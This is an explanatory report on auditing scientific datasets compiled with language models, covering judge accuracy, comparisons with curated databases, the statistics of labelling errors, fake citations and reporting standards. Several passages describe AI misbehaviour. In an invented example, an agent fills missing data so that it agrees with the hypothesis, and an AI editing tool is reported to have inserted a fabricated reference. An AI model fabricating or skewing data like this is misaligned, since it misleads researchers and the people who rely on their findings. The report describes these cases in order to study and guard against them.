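Starling produced about 6.3 million entries at roughly $0.001 each. Most of that cost is extraction, which ranges from $3,233 on the team's own computers to $12,448 on rented ones. These totals exclude the earlier work of converting and tagging the articles.

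### How far to trust the judge

The dataset's 6.3 million entries were too many to check by hand, so Jones and colleagues used model judges to estimate the error rate. They first compared one judge with six human annotators, who marked entries on passage into the brain and on lethal doses. The annotators accepted 97.3% of the brain entries and 94.0% of the lethal-dose entries. On 20 entries per task that all six had marked, the judge's verdicts matched the annotators' 95.8% and 92.0% of the time. The annotators' verdicts matched each other slightly less often, 95.1% and 90.6% of the time.

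This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the entries were good. If the shared entries were typical, a judge that accepted every entry would have agreed with the annotators about 97% and 94% of the time, more often than the real judge did. The test shows that the judge seldom rejects a good entry, but it included too few bad ones to show how many the judge would catch.

*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) describes a harder test, on entries about catalysts that break down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. People checked 112 entries against the papers and agreed with a model judge on 96 (85.7%), so the judge was wrong about one entry in seven. The judge did much better than a simpler program that compares entries with reference data. Only one of the two was right in 51 cases, and in 43 of those it was the judge. All 49 entries that both the judge and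 the program accepted were correct, although with a sample this small the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

For the error rates of the finished datasets, Jones and colleagues had two large models examine at least 3,000 entries per task that Starling's own judge had accepted:

| Dataset | Entries | Rejected by Claude Opus 4.7 | Rejected by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between genes and diseases | 3.0 million | 0.88% | 5.70% |
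| Location of proteins in the cell | 1.8 million | 1.12% | 5.56% |
| Chemical reactions | 917,000 | 4.68% | 7.78% |
| Passage into the brain | 305,000 | 4.05% | 5.88% |
| Oral bioavailability | 164,000 | 0.56% | 5.06% |
| Lethal doses | 92,000 | 3.89% | 5.72% |

For genes and diseases, Opus 4.7's error rate implies about 26,000 wrong entries, and GPT-5.4's implies about 171,000. The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the gap, so the two models must have applied the same five points differently. GPT-5.4 is also not an independent check, because Starling's judge, a smaller model, was trained on its verdicts. GPT-5.4's rejections therefore partly measure how imperfectly the judge copied it. Opus 4.7 had no part in training the judge, but its lower figure isn't necessarily right.

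Closer agreement wouldn't prove the records correct either. The two model judges in Lu's audit of superconductors had similar acceptance rates, but Lu warns that their agreement reflects how the models behave and doesn't guarantee that the records are right. Lu also notes that a judge that sees only one sentence rejects correct entries when the paper names the material elsewhere.

A person who spent one minute on each of the 3 million gene–disease entries would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, this would cost $1 million, compared with less than $2,000 for extracting the entries.

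### Starling against four databases

For each existing database, the team took the molecules for which Starling had at least three entries and compared the majority of those entries with the database's label. For lethal doses, they counted a difference of more than about threefold as a disagreement. Where Starling and the database agreed, the team presumed that both were right. Where they disagreed, human annotators read the documents behind Starling's entries and decided which was wrong, or that the literature was ambiguous.

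The percentages below are shares of all molecules compared, including those on which the two sides agreed. The last column shows what Starling's results would be if it were wrong in every ambiguous case.

| Database | Disagreements | Database wrong | Starling wrong | Ambiguous | Starling, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3DB (passage into the brain) | 316 | 214 (19.7%) | 20 (1.8%) | 78 | 9.0% |
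| BBB_Martins (passage into the brain) | 138 | 98 (16.5%) | 10 (1.7%) | 30 | 6.7% |
| Bioavailability_Ma (oral bioavailability) | 34 | 25 (7.3%) | 0 | 9 | 2.6% |
| LD50_Zhu (lethal doses) | 95 | 37 (5.5%) | 10 (1.5%) | 48 | 8.6% |

(The outcomes for B3DB add up to 312, which leaves four disagreements without a verdict.)

BBB_Martins contains some obvious errors. It lists levodopa as unable to enter the brain, but levodopa is a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease and has to enter the brain to work. Of Starling's 2,503 entries on levodopa, 91% record it as entering the brain. BBB_Martins also lists thiopental as unable to enter the brain, although it is an anaesthetic that acts there within moments of injection.

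Even so, the design of the comparison limits what one can conclude from 19.7% against 1.8%. It covers 1,086 of the roughly 7,800 molecules in B3DB, all of them studied often enough to give Starling three entries, and the error rate for the others could be higher or lower. Starling also had the advantage of a vote, in which two correct entries could override a wrong one, whereas B3DB has only one label per molecule. Someone who uses Starling's entries one at a time should expect an error rate closer to the judges' estimates for the brain dataset, 4.1% and 5.9%.

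This comparison does not reveal errors that both sides share, such as a mistake from the literature repeated in both the database and Starling's entries. Jones and colleagues therefore call both rates lower bounds. The annotators also worked from documents that Starling had found, so they may not have seen evidence supporting the database.

Even if Starling were wrong in every ambiguous case, it would still have a lower error rate than three of the four databases. For lethal doses, half the disagreements were ambiguous, and Starling's error rate could be higher than the database's.

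The ambiguity often comes from asking for one label when the true answer depends on the conditions. Starling found at least two different outcomes for a third of the molecules with more than five entries on passage into the brain or lethal doses, with each outcome in at least a fifth of the entries. When papers report several lethal doses for the same molecule, the route by which the animals received it explains more than half of the variation on average. A table with one cell per molecule has no place to record the route, and careful copying can't fix that design fault.

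Indirect evidence also suggests that Starling's entries contain real information. When the team added them to the training data of a program that predicts oral bioavailability, its score on an existing test rose from 0.692 to 0.779, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. For predicting passage into the brain, the score fell from 0.916 to 0.909. The test answers come from databases compiled by people, which also contain errors, so a small change in either direction means little.

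Starling can't simply replace the databases, because it also omits much of what they contain. Its dataset on oral bioavailability includes 96% of the molecules in the corresponding older collection, but the figure is 44% for passage into the brain and 32% for lethal doses. Some of the missing values may never have appeared in a PubMed article.

The four databases in the comparison all describe small molecules. Jones and colleagues did not check ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease, in this way, although Starling's gene–disease dataset is six times as large. They state that Starling records the claims in papers at face value, without weighing one source against another, and that its data do not meet ClinVar's standard of evidence. An entry drawn from a weak study can still pass all five of the judge's points.

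### What specialist curators achieve

Some human-compiled databases are much more accurate than B3DB appears to be. *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) examined EcoCyc, which covers the bacterium *E. coli*, and the Candida Genome Database, which covers a group of yeasts. Both employ biologists with doctorates to read papers and enter the facts. Scientists and doctoral students from outside each database chose facts from random gene pages and looked for them in the cited papers. They found 10 errors in 633 facts, or 1.6%. The study also cites an earlier check of protein interaction databases, which found an error rate of 3.8%.

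The checkers made mistakes too. They first reported 21 errors, but only 10 remained after the curators and checkers reviewed them together. In some cases the checker had missed a fact that was in the paper. In four others the fact was true but came from a different paper. Keseler and colleagues didn't count these four as errors because they wouldn't mislead a user about the biology. Anyone who needs each fact to cite the right paper would count them, which raises the error rate to 2.2%.

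The curators' errors resemble those of models. For example, they attached descriptions of mutants to the wrong gene. One curator overlooked a figure showing the results for several genes and relied on a confusingly worded summary in the text.

Keseler and colleagues checked whether the cited source supports each entry, which is roughly what the model judges checked for Starling. The curators' error rate of 1.6% is lower than GPT-5.4's estimate for any of Starling's datasets and falls in the middle of Opus 4.7's estimates. The 19.7% for B3DB is how often the database's label is wrong when judged against all the papers that Starling found, so a label can match the paper it came from and still count as wrong. Neither the 1.6% nor the 19.7% covers omissions.

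A database with curators may also contain many entries that no curator has read. BioCyc, a large collection of databases on microbes, starts from genomes in which software has predicted what each protein does. Curators then revise selected databases using published experiments. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bacterial genomes before and after this work. The curators had renamed about a quarter of the proteins. Many changes only tidied the wording, but on average 13% of the proteins in a genome received a new name that changed the recorded information about their function.

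The share ranged from 5.3% to 22.7%. It was lowest for a genome that another laboratory had already curated, which suggests that expert work removes errors. Some changes made a vague description more exact rather than correcting a mistake. BioCyc's uncurated databases still contain any errors the software made, so users need to know whether an entry comes from a curated database.

People and models may also fail on different fields of the same table. Li, Deslandes and Zhang (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, had small models and an expert fill in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The best model averaged 86.0% accuracy. It was better than the expert at writing dates in the required format and splitting measurements into their parts, but worse at clinical terms and at negation, as when a report mentions a finding only to rule it out. A single overall accuracy figure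 for each would hide these differences, which suggest giving dates and measurements to the model and clinical terms and negation to a person.

### Faults that models found in human data

In the calcium experiment by Romanov and colleagues, the language models exposed errors in a table that scientists had compiled with care. The table had a wrong conversion factor, wrong magnesium values and a wrong temperature, given as 25 °C instead of "room temperature". It comes from a 2006 review whose first author, Steven Niederer, is also an author of the new study, and it had supplied values for a mathematical model of how heart muscle contracts.

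This is an example of false precision in data compiled by people. Somebody had probably replaced a vague phrase with the temperature it usually stands for, and the table did not distinguish that number from a measured one. The errors remained for about twenty years, although anyone with the papers could have found them.

The models exposed these errors by extracting the data afresh, without seeing the table. Asking a model to review a finished table works much less well. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* tested a model on planted errors, and the model overlooked 40 cells with swapped values. It also confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. When the same type of objective was entered for every source, the model accepted it for all seven sources where it was wrong. It recognised one of four random pieces of text as out of place. Builders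 who want to test a human-compiled table would therefore do better to have a model compile part of it again and compare the two versions.

Comparing published references can also reveal errors. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites*, a column for engineers, reports that three major reference works give different boiling points for more than half of 73 common chemicals. Some of the differences are large enough to affect engineering calculations. One of the works, the CRC Handbook, even gives inconsistent data for the same compound, depending on how the reader looks it up. These are well-known chemicals, and boiling points are among the easiest properties to measure. A model that correctly copied a value from one of these books would be marked wrong if checked against another that gives a different value.

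### When two experts disagree

Some fields in a dataset may have no right answer, unlike a conversion factor or a boiling point, which has one even if a reference work gets it wrong. In the organoid test of Romanov and colleagues, two human reviewers answered 23 questions about each of ten papers and disagreed in 48 of the 230 cases (20.9%). Seven of the questions accounted for two thirds of the disagreements.

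The reviewers differed most over whether papers had followed the guidelines for testing how the tissue functions. They disagreed on half of these answers, and every time the second reviewer thought the paper had reported the item and the first did not. Careless slips would have gone both ways, so the two were probably applying different standards for how much detail counts as reporting.

Disagreement between the reviewers limits the score any model can reach. On each disputed question, a yes or no matches one reviewer and contradicts the other. A model that gave the shared answer whenever the reviewers agreed would match them 89.6% of the time on average (79.1% plus half of 20.9%). The seven models averaged 81.1%, so more than half of their apparent error comes from the reviewers' disagreement.

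The models agreed with the first reviewer in 83.9% of cases, more often than the second reviewer did (79.1%). They agreed with the second reviewer in 78.2%. For some models, the choice of reviewer changed the score by as much as 7.8 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between models that studies report. For the fifth of the questions on which the reviewers disagreed, "accuracy" means agreement with one of them until someone defines the data field more exactly.

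People who have discussed their definitions can agree much more closely. In *OpenExtract* (2026), two researchers each extracted 150 cells from ten papers and reached a kappa of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the first researcher and three models ranged from 0.512 to 0.784. The paper attributes the gap to the researchers' discussions of how to interpret the fields, which the prompt could not fully capture, and adds that many of its questions have no single correct answer.

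Two human extractors may agree closely only because they share a convention. If they don't write the convention down beside the field, a model can't follow it, and a later user of the dataset may interpret the same cell differently.

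## Deciding whether to rely on a dataset a model helped to build

Any large dataset probably contains some wrong entries, whoever compiled it. Before relying on one, a researcher needs to know how those errors could affect the result and whether anyone has looked for them.

### What wrong entries do to a result

Suppose 40% of the entries in one group have some feature, compared with 20% in another, and a model records the feature as yes or no. If 10% of its answers flip at random, the 40% loses 4 points to false noes and gains 6 from false yeses, which makes 42%. In the other group, 20% becomes 26%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, or 80% of its true size. If a share f of the answers flips:

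- measured difference = true difference × (1 − 2f)

Detecting a difference 80% as large takes about 1.6 times as many entries. Random errors therefore tend to hide real differences and rarely create false ones.

Errors that follow the researcher's hypothesis can create an association that doesn't exist. In the invented example of the whale strandings, suppose the table records whether the magnetic field is unusual at 100 beaches with strandings and 100 without, and that it is in fact unusual at 30% of the beaches in each group. The agent finds no data for ten beaches in each group and fills the gaps as the hypothesis predicts, with yes where whales strand and no where they don't. The other 90 beaches in each group include 27 with an unusual field, so the table shows an unusual field at 37% of beaches with strandings and 27% of those without.

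About 10 of the 200 answers are wrong, half the error rate of the previous example, but they create a false ten-point difference. With 100 beaches per group, chance could still explain that difference. With 300 per group and the same share of gaps, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Adding entries compensates for random errors, but it makes this kind of false result look more certain.

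One precaution is to leave the hypothesis out of the request to the model. Another is to keep gaps in the dataset blank, then run the analysis twice, filling them first in favour of the hypothesis and then against it. Here, the difference could be anywhere from +10 to −10 points, so these data can't settle the question.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as sorting political texts by ideology. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half. The models' labels hid real effects more often than they produced false ones,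 as one would expect from random errors. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates near 70%.

These labels required judgement, so the rates would probably be lower for values that a model only has to copy. But a researcher can also change the result through the choice of model and prompt. By picking from the combinations they had tested, Baumann and colleagues could make an effect look significant for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. Relying on just 100 human labels kept false effects to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, human labels did not prevent missed effects, and even with 1,000 of them about 20% of the conclusions were wrong.

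The best comparison for a dataset extracted from papers is a study of intercropping, the practice of growing two crops in the same field. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) repeated a published analysis that had used 746 hand-collected records to test whether crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. Six open models extracted the data again from 90 of the papers, using three methods. The best method averaged 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most combinations of model and method got the direction of the relationship right but not its size. A dataset like this might help a researcher decide whether the question deserves more study, but a farmer could not use it to work out how much land a planting scheme would save.

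The same mislabelled entry can be harmless in one calculation and serious in another. *MetaRigor* (2026) describes an agent that had to extract deaths within 90 days from a stroke trial and entered deaths in hospital instead. The trial compared surgical removal of the clot, along with medical treatment, with medical treatment alone:

| Deaths | With clot removal | Medical treatment alone | Ratio of the risks | Difference |
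|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital (entered) | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 44 of 174 (25.3%) | 0.93 | 1.7 points |
| Within 90 days (wanted) | 68 of 177 (38.4%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | 0.93 | 3.1 points |

An analysis that combines ratios would hardly change, but one that estimates how many deaths the treatment prevents would get little more than half the right number. For another trial in *MetaRigor*, an automated system entered 58 bad outcomes in the treated group instead of 36. That makes the group's risk 1.6 times the correct figure, enough to make a treatment that cuts the risk by a third look slightly harmful.

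### Whether publication filters out false entries

Authors, reviewers and editors can all catch a false entry before publication. The best evidence on how well they do this concerns references to papers that don't exist.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some references fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as a garbled title, so the team took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The team estimates that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. The team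 considers this estimate conservative because it includes only references whose titles don't exist.

The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references, 4,046 in just over three years, but an equally clear rise. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 by early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Topaz said in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that some of the invented references already appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

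For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in the whole period. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team used identifiers to verify 97.1 million of an initial 126 million references. Invented references often lack a working identifier, so many were probably among the 29 million left out. The higher estimate includes such references, but anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it.

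Publication filters out some invented references. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Grounded AI, a company that screens references, flags about ten times as many fake references in submissions as in published work. But when Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints with unmatched references, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

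These findings are compatible because a preprint rejected by journals has no published version to trace. Editors seem better at rejecting bad papers than at removing one bad reference from a paper they accept. A dataset's builder should therefore not expect reviewers to find a few false entries scattered through an otherwise good table.

Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that an AI tool added an invented source to Topaz's own paper. Topaz routinely used such tools to polish grammar and formatting, and learned of the false source only when the journal queried it a few weeks after submission. Someone who asks only for polishing has no obvious reason to recheck the references. A model that tidies the units or column names in a table that has already been checked can likewise introduce errors. The last check should come after the model's last edit, or a program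 should at least compare the checked and final versions cell by cell.

### Why measurements are harder to check than references

An invented data value is harder to catch than an invented citation, because public indexes list most papers but no index lists every correct melting point. Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, makes this argument about genetics, where a model can invent a link between a gene variant and a disease and give it a believable effect size. If the link enters a database, other programs may treat it as established. A later model trained on that database may then repeat the link, and researchers may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Greenbaum doesn't measure how often this happens.

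Invented references are a smaller problem than inaccurate descriptions of real ones. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites an analysis of how medical papers describe their sources. Almost 17% of the descriptions were inaccurate, and about half of those had major errors. That is roughly 60 times the rate of invented references in PubMed Central. So a dataset whose references all exist may still have many wrong values, and the low rates in the two audits are little help in estimating how many.

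Because users can't look up most values in an index, they depend on the records the authors kept. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether claims made by AI systems that carry out research agreed with the sources, code and experiments behind them. Across three existing systems, 14 of 344 checks found a mismatch, but another 172 (50%) were inconclusive because the records were insufficient. For the team's own system, which keeps source passages and logs, 3 of 362 checks found a mismatch and 26 (7%) were inconclusive.

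The team was judging its own system against rivals, but the comparison still shows that a low count of confirmed errors can mislead. In the three existing systems, only 4% of the checks found a mismatch, but half could not be completed. An entry that nobody can check may be right, but users have no grounds to assume it is.

### What a dataset's authors should report

Some of the most detailed rules come from organisations that publish systematic reviews. Cochrane and three similar bodies support the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) explains what these mean for review authors. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They should declare any use of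 AI that makes or suggests judgements, including data extraction.

The table compares these rules with what a dataset's user needs.

| What to report | What a user can do with it | Does the joint statement ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Look up its known weaknesses or repeat the run | Yes |
| Instructions and field definitions | See what each column means and whether the model could leave blanks | Yes, where practical |
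| Supporting passage and page for each value | Check any entry quickly | Not specifically, but it asks for the model's outputs where practical |
| Share of entries checked, how they were chosen, and who checked them | Tell a random sample from a few convenient papers | Only in general terms, as steps taken to verify outputs |
| Errors found in each field | Avoid or recheck a bad column | It asks for evidence that the tool is suitable, but not for these counts |
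| Estimated omissions | Judge whether missing entries could change the result | No |
| Other models and prompts tried | See whether the authors could have picked a favourable result | No |

The last four items take a few sentences to report. For a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 melting points, the authors might write that a chemist who had not seen the model's values checked 60 random entries, each from a different paper. The chemist found no wrong compounds, one wrong temperature and nine wrong purities, so the authors rechecked the whole purity column. They also searched 20 random papers by hand and found 50 entries, 44 of which were in the table. A user then knows that up to about 8% of the temperatures may be wrong, and that the table lacks roughly 12% of the entries in the papers it covers.

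Journals usually ask for less. Naddaf and Quill report that most publishers require authors to disclose AI use but differ on which uses count. Authors often don't comply. Bove cites a medical journal that found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, but only 9% of authors disclosed any when asked. Under the joint statement, authors generally don't have to declare AI that improves spelling and grammar, so Topaz might not have had to declare the tool that inserted the false source.

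The preprint server arXiv allows the use of AI, but under a policy it clarified in 2026, authors who evidently didn't check the AI's output face a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the evidence arXiv looks for, such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. After the suspension, it may require some authors to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically for their next three papers.

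Integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past its moderators before the change. The rule also covers only obvious signs of carelessness. It would catch a placeholder left in a table of melting points, but not the 118 °C entered for ester E, which looks like any other melting point.

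### Correction or retraction

Editors and researchers disagree about what to do about published papers with invented references. In a commentary on the Lancet audit, two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retraction because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the reference supports the results. In one paper from the audit, 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Topaz similarly thinks a correction may be more proportionate when those few references are incidental to the findings.

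Every entry in a dataset is potential evidence. Resnik and Hosseini argue that an invented reference can count as fabricated data under US federal rules if it directly supports the findings and the researcher didn't check the model's output. In their example, a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a drug reaction, but none of the five exists. They consider it reckless not to check, because the risk is well known. They admit that the people who wrote the definition of misconduct over two decades ago probably weren't thinking of such cases. The rules exclude honest error, so a log of the checks can also protect the researchers who built the dataset.

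Resnik and Hosseini don't extend the charge to citing real papers for claims that aren't in them, which they call poor scholarship. That distinction is reasonable for assigning blame but a poor way to judge the damage. Recording deaths in hospital as deaths within 90 days can distort an analysis as much as inventing deaths would.

Correcting a dataset is easier than correcting an argument, because the authors can change one entry and release a new version. They should publish the old value, the new value and the reason, so that people who used the earlier version can tell whether to repeat their analysis. Old copies can stay in use for years. Researchers were still using the melting points from US patents nearly ten years later. Greenbaum proposes that journals and databases make it possible to retract a false finding throughout the system. Even then, someone would have to retrain any program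 that had learned from it.

Whether a correction is enough also depends on the records kept. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper when its authors can document how the false references arose and show that the rest is reliable. A dataset's compilers can do the same if they have kept the supporting passages and the log. Otherwise, they may have to withdraw the whole table or compile it again.

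### Matching the checking to the use

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, defended its policy by arguing that if authors clearly didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). An invented reference shows that the authors skipped an easy check, which gives readers reason to doubt that they did the harder ones, though the rest of the paper may still be correct. Likewise, an invented entry in a table that its authors describe as fully checked casts doubt on that description.

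Flemyng and colleagues instead ask authors to consider who will use a review and for what purpose, and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. They also point out that people working alone make mistakes. When one person screens abstracts for a rapid review, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%, and a model acting as a second reader could reduce that risk.

Unchecked entries are not worthless. In the calcium and psychology tests, models that received the right papers got about 80% to 96% of cells right. But the user of an unchecked table doesn't know where in that range it falls, or whether the errors are concentrated in the one column that matters. Matching the checks to the use is therefore the better policy, provided that someone has measured the errors. The levels below are suggestions that follow from the effects of each kind of error:

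| Use of the dataset | Errors that matter most | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers to read | Omissions, since a false lead costs only a few minutes | Look up the papers and estimate what is missing |
| Training a program to predict a property | Errors that repeat a pattern, which the program will learn | Measure the error rate of each field on a random sample |
| Comparing two groups | Errors that differ between the groups | Sample each group separately, with a checker who doesn't know which group an entry belongs to |
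| Combining a few medical trials | Any error, since one trial can decide the result | Have two people check every value against its source |

A dataset can be good enough for one of these uses and not for another, so its authors shouldn't simply call it "validated". If they report their checks in detail, each user can decide what else to check. For instance, a user who wants to compare two groups can add entries from the smaller group to the sample already checked.

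If the authors report no checks, a user can still draw a random sample and compare it with the sources, starting with the fields the result depends on. But if the entries don't name their sources, the user would have to find each source again, and until then could use the table only to decide what to look up.
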